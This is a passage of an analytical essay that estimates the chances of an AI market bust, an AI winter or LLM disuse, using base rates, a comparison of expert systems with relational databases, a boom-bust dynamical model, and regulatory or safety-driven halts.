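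Using analogies more systematically can improve forecasts, however. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and noted which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An administrator then worked out a forecast from each list. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, or 60% for experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

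Kaplan worked at Teknowledge and has lived through four bubbles, so he fits that last description quite well and his forecast deserves some weight. But even the best group in the study was wrong four times in ten, and predicting a decision in a conflict is a different task from predicting how an industry will fare.

Listing the cases also makes it easier to see whether somebody has picked only the ones that suit the conclusion. In Fortune (2026), Ahamed compares AI with railways, the fibre-optic network and the boom of the 1920s, and says that spending on this scale "did not end well". Choosing cases of a similar size is sensible, but these are among the most famous crashes in economic history, so readers can't tell from them how many equally large booms ended quietly.

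### Larger reference classes

Bigger sets of cases exist, but they count different things, so their base rates can't simply be compared.

| Reference class | One case | Bad outcome | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology booms that needed physical construction | A whole boom | A bust | About 3 in 4 |
| Fields within AI | One field in one year | Funding fell by more than half | 14 in 84 |
| AI as a whole since 1956 | The whole 70 years | Money and people left together | Once |
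| Financial markets since the 1840s | Six months | A major crash | 5.7% |

A yearly rate can look low even when the rate for a whole boom is high, because a boom lasts several years. If a field of AI has a 14 in 84 chance of losing more than half its funding in any one year, its chance of at least one such loss over five years is about 60%. A 5.7% chance of a crash in six months becomes about 30% over three years. Both calculations assume that each period is independent of the last, which is unlikely in a boom.

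**Booms that needed construction.** The first row comes from William Gildea's *Borrowed Time* (2026), a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had booms that required building something physical, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. Warren and Gildea's examples are British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

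Gildea's class fits the present boom, with its data centres, much better than it fits the 1980s boom. Expert systems were mostly software, and even Lisp machines didn't require a national building programme. A forecaster who uses this class therefore makes little use of the comparison with the 1980s.

The 75% base rate also depends on what counts as a bust. The median fall among the busts was 58%, so counting only falls of at least that size would halve the base rate to about 38%. The 200 booms weren't all independent, because a general crash can end several at once, so the range of 70% to 80% in the earlier table would be too narrow for them. Booms that ended spectacularly are also easier to find in the records than ones that faded or turned into steady growth, which could make busts look more common than they were.

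The 75% figure is a base rate for market falls, so it doesn't measure how often people stop using a technology. People kept riding bicycles after the makers' shares collapsed, and nuclear plants still supply almost a fifth of America's electricity.

**Fields within AI.** The 914 companies in Huxiu's analysis come from a dataset by the Chinese publication Beating. Beating identified at least 15 technologies that had attracted investors since 1956, from expert systems to humanoid robots, then looked for important companies in industry rankings, stock exchange listings, research reports and databases of closed companies. Including closed companies avoids counting only the survivors, but the dataset probably misses small firms that nobody ranked or wrote about.

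The clearest recent collapse was in funding for AI that automates office work. Companies in this field raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and less than $700 million a year over the next two years, a drop of 86%. Computer vision and medical AI also lost most of their funding after their peaks. But private investment in AI as a whole fell by only 28% between 2021 and 2023, then more than tripled by 2025, as investors moved to the companies developing the most advanced models.

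Investors also sometimes return to a field. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023, and $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. Most of the new money went to one company, Waymo.

The late 1980s were the exception. Attendance at AAAI, the main American AI conference, fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, a 74% drop. Attendance measures interest rather than investment, so it isn't directly comparable with the recent funding figures. Together, though, they suggest that collapses within AI are common but AI winters are rare.

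A collapse in LLM funding could spread through AI in a way that the collapse in computer vision funding did not, because investors leaving one AI field need another to move to. AI companies received 35% of American venture capital in 2021 and 83% in 2026, and much of it went to LLM developers. Companies in many other AI fields now build their products on LLMs or run them on the same chips. The 1980s were similar, since the companies selling expert system shells and Lisp machines depended on the same customers.

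**Dated promises.** The dataset also contains 239 public promises or predictions with a target date, and lists outcomes for 124 of them. Of those 124, 13 (about 10%) had been kept on time, five late and 17 in part, while 89 had not been kept. Most of the others presumably weren't due yet.

Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mainly about self-driving cars and robots, and kept five of them on time. Of the other 161, eight (5%) were kept on time, almost the same share as for the full list, so including him barely changes the result. A bigger problem is that 95 of the promises were about self-driving, which makes the list a poor sample of what people have promised about LLMs.

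Missed deadlines are also a weak sign of a bust. Companies kept only six of the 95 self-driving promises, but investors put more money into the field in 2026 than in any earlier year.

**Warnings in the press.** *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) describes a study of 170 years of financial journalism that puts the chance of an AI bubble at 97%. The researchers, from London Business School and Cambridge, used an LLM to go through about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. The LLM found substantial discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of them, according to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026). The LLM scored these for signs of speculation, and the researchers fed the scores into three statistical models.

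Only one of the three models gives the 97% figure. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, puts the other two at around 40%. According to the report, the articles end in 2013 and the researchers extended the index to September 2026. Such a large gap between models using the same articles is a good reason not to rely on the highest figure. The chance of being in a bubble also differs from the chance of a crash by a certain date, because a bubble can keep growing for years.

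The study's findings about journalists may be more useful. According to the same report, the press has on average implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, when the actual frequency was 5.7%. Journalists warn of crashes so often that a single warning is of very little use to a forecaster, but an unusual increase in warnings is more informative. Crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%, according to the report, though major crashes are so rare that this may have happened only a few times.

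Huxiu counts 58 public warnings about an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. But many of these institutions were reacting to the same share prices and spending plans, so their warnings are much weaker evidence than 58 independent ones would be.

### A similar start with a better ending

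A forecaster can't use any of these datasets to work out which features of expert systems mattered. It helps to compare expert systems with a technology that started in much the same way but succeeded. Relational databases, such as Oracle's, are a good choice.

Communications of the ACM lists several things that databases had in common with expert systems besides bold ideas. Company and university laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, with the database prototypes coming mainly from IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Start-ups with close ties to universities sold both as platforms on which customers could build their own systems. Pioneers of each eventually won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

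Someone who knew only these shared features would have had no reason to forecast different endings. LLMs have many of them too, but that isn't evidence of a collapse. The features that help a forecast are the ones that differed between the cases.

| | Relational databases | Expert systems | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential customers | Nearly every organisation with records | Organisations with a suitable narrow task | Nearly every organisation with office work |
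| Uses of one system | Many programs share the same data | Usually one | Many |
| Getting started | Enter records the company already keeps | Interview specialists and write rules | Type a request |
| Errors | Usually come from wrong data or a badly written query | Come from missing or conflicting rules | Can appear even when the request and the data are right |
| Computer | An ordinary one | At first, often a Lisp machine | Special chips, which the customer can rent by the token |

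LLMs are closer to databases in most rows of the table. The main exception is errors. A company can safely build its payroll on a database because the same query on the same records gives the same correct answer, and LLMs don't offer that yet.

Comparing two technologies can't show which row of the table was decisive, or whether something outside the table was. Computer-aided design, a third case, helps a little with the last row. In the early 1980s, engineers ran it on expensive systems that combined special hardware and software. Cheaper workstations and PCs ruined several of the companies that sold these systems, much as they ruined Symbolics, but engineers went on to use computer-aided design far more. Special hardware seems to have endangered sellers in both cases, but to have endangered the technology only when customers had other reasons to give it up.

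Database investors also lost money, even though the technology succeeded. In 1990 Oracle had to restate its earnings after recording sales too early. It laid off about 400 people and its shares fell sharply, but its customers kept using their databases.

### Grading the similarities

The table below grades six features of the present boom by how much each should change a forecast. A feature graded weak should multiply or divide the odds by less than about 1.5, a moderate one by 1.5 to 3, and a strong one by more than 3. The grades are judgements, since nobody has counted these features across a large set of booms.

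| Feature | Market fall | AI winter | Technology disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Weak, more likely | Weak, more likely | Little effect |
| Failed pilots | Weak, more likely | Weak, more likely | Weak, more likely |
| Maintenance burden | Weak, more likely | Weak, more likely | Moderate, more likely where private facts change quickly |
| Revenue | Weak, less likely | Moderate, less likely | Strong, less likely |
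| Debt | Moderate, more likely | Weak, more likely | Little effect |
| Hardware competition | Moderate, more likely for chipmakers | Little effect | Weak, less likely |

Hype is of little use in a forecast because it has preceded both good and bad outcomes, and almost every boom has some by definition. Failed pilots are only slightly more useful, because ordinary software projects often fail too.

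The need for maintenance is the most useful similarity for forecasting disuse, because the burden falls on customers, who can stop using a system whatever investors think. But the burden probably outweighs the benefit in only a minority of uses, and DEC kept XCON for years despite the effort it required.

Revenue is strong evidence that AI will not fall into disuse, but it protects investors much less because share prices already reflect large expected increases in sales. Warren and Gildea treat demand as AI's main advantage over past busts, though that advantage will last only if sales keep up with construction.

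Warren and Gildea also identify two traits that AI does share with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and much of the construction is funded from outside, often with debt. Debt gets the higher grade of the two because it can force a company to sell assets or stop building at a bad time. If a data centre's owner goes bankrupt, a new owner can still run LLMs there, so debt has little effect on whether the technology falls out of use.

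Calculating precise likelihood ratios for these traits would require knowing how common they were among the quarter of booms that didn't end in a bust. Applying the full adjustment for debt to Gildea's 75% would also be wrong. Many of the booms behind that figure probably relied on borrowing too, so the base rate already includes some of debt's effect.

Revenue is the most informative feature in the table for forecasting one ending, and debt is the most informative for another. The two booms differ in both. The best-known similarities, hype and failed pilots, have the lowest grades.

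The signs to watch also depend on the ending being forecast. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), a review of earlier technology booms, recommends tracking whether AI use keeps growing and the models keep improving. If either stalls, it predicts a "dashed expectations" ending, in which the technology brings smaller benefits than people hoped, at least for some years. It also recommends watching whether businesses gain enough productivity to justify the cost, and whether investors are buying shares only because prices have been rising.

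EconoFact describes another possible outcome. If AI becomes a standard product that many companies can supply, competition will hold down sellers' profits, and the gains will go to the businesses that use it. In December 2025, EconoFact called income from AI software "quite limited", which was reasonable evidence for this outcome. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown roughly tenfold, so that evidence is now weaker.

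A technology can also fall out of use because a better one arrives. In the review's example, railways replaced many canals that had been useful for decades, and EconoFact suggests that a better kind of AI could do the same to LLMs. Revenue is weaker evidence against this kind of decline, since canals had paying customers until railways arrived.

### A model of boom and bust

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how a boom turns into a bust, which counting past busts doesn't explain. In it, a bust can happen without bad news from outside. The model tracks supply (x), unmet demand (y) and investment (z) for each technology. A prime mark means a quantity's rate of change.

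- Supply: x′ = bz − dx
- Demand: y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- Investment: z′ = αxy − cz

Investment adds to supply, which wears out at rate d. Demand grows towards a limit, u, and drops as supply satisfies it. When supply meets demand, the resulting sales attract more investment, which then fades at rate c. The most important number is α, which controls how strongly sales attract investment.

With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, supply dies out if α is below 0.001, the market stabilizes if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and booms and busts repeat forever if α is higher. Investment made during the boom keeps adding to supply after customers have bought what they wanted. Sales and investment then drop, the extra supply wears out, demand recovers, and the cycle starts again.

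The model then links ten technologies, each to five others on average. When demand for related technologies is higher than demand for a given technology, that technology's limit u rises at a speed set by σ. These links make the market less stable. With α at only 0.001, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 turns a steady market into an irregular series of booms and busts. Two simulations that start with demand differing by 0.01 soon follow completely different paths, so nobody could predict the timing of a bust far ahead. The booms tend to get larger until demand finally collapses to zero.

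All ten technologies in the model have identical values, and the limit on demand can rise but never fall. The model has no prices, debt or competing companies, and the technology's performance never changes. Roman and Bertolotti picked the values to illustrate the possible behaviours and did not estimate them from real industries. Nobody knows α or σ for AI, so the model can't show whether AI is in the stable range.

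The main real-world evidence for the model is a graph of 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates that people bought largely in the hope of reselling them. The pattern of trades resembles the simulated booms and busts, but many other models could also produce irregular peaks. The data end in April 2021, before the NFT market collapsed, so they can't be used to confirm the model's final fall to zero.

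Roman and Bertolotti see the same mechanisms in the 1980s, when heavy funding inflated the industry and research was concentrated in a few firms and laboratories that relied on one technique. They accept that the AI winter also had intellectual causes. They recommend slowing investment today and using open standards to spread knowledge between technologies. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own results, because the linked market becomes unstable when knowledge spreads faster.

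One result may be more relevant to AI. In the model, networks become unstable sooner when a few technologies have most of the connections, because a boom at the centre spreads everywhere. The AI industry depends heavily on a few developers and one main chipmaker, so it is plausible to worry about concentration. But the model is untested, so this result should hardly change the forecast.

### A halt because AI is too dangerous

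Roman and Bertolotti mention a sudden regulatory change as one possible trigger for an AI winter, and Senator fears that a disaster could lead to heavy regulation. The 1980s are almost no help in estimating how likely this is, because customers and funders left expert systems over their limited abilities. The current boom could also end because governments, courts or the developers themselves decide that AI is too capable.

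Developers had already begun to delay new models by autumn 2026. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

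So far these pauses have been short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying one model by six weeks while still selling the others is much less severe than an AI winter.

A court could go much further and block development of the most advanced models. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to seek such an order. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the company leaders' own warnings about the technology. Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued four developers, claiming that the company leaders' public support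 for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. These cases show that some people want to stop AI and others want to speed it up, but they are little help in predicting what a court will decide, because anyone can file a lawsuit.

Other technologies make better reference cases than expert systems here, though their outcomes differed greatly. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers resumed them under safety rules after a conference the next year, and a large biotechnology industry followed. In American nuclear power, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to stricter regulation when companies were already cancelling orders because of rising costs. Construction of new plants almost stopped for decades, though most existing plants kept running.

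If a halt to AI stopped developers from training stronger models but let them keep selling current ones, customers would lose little at first, and developers would save the cost of training. Shareholders would still lose heavily, because current share prices assume years of growth. If governments also banned existing models, people would have to stop using LLMs even though they wanted to continue. Revenue makes it very unlikely that LLMs will fall out of use without a ban, but it would not keep them in use under one.

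Unlike the other risks, this one grows as AI improves. Stronger models make customers less likely to leave in disappointment, as they did with expert systems, but give governments and developers more reason to call a halt.
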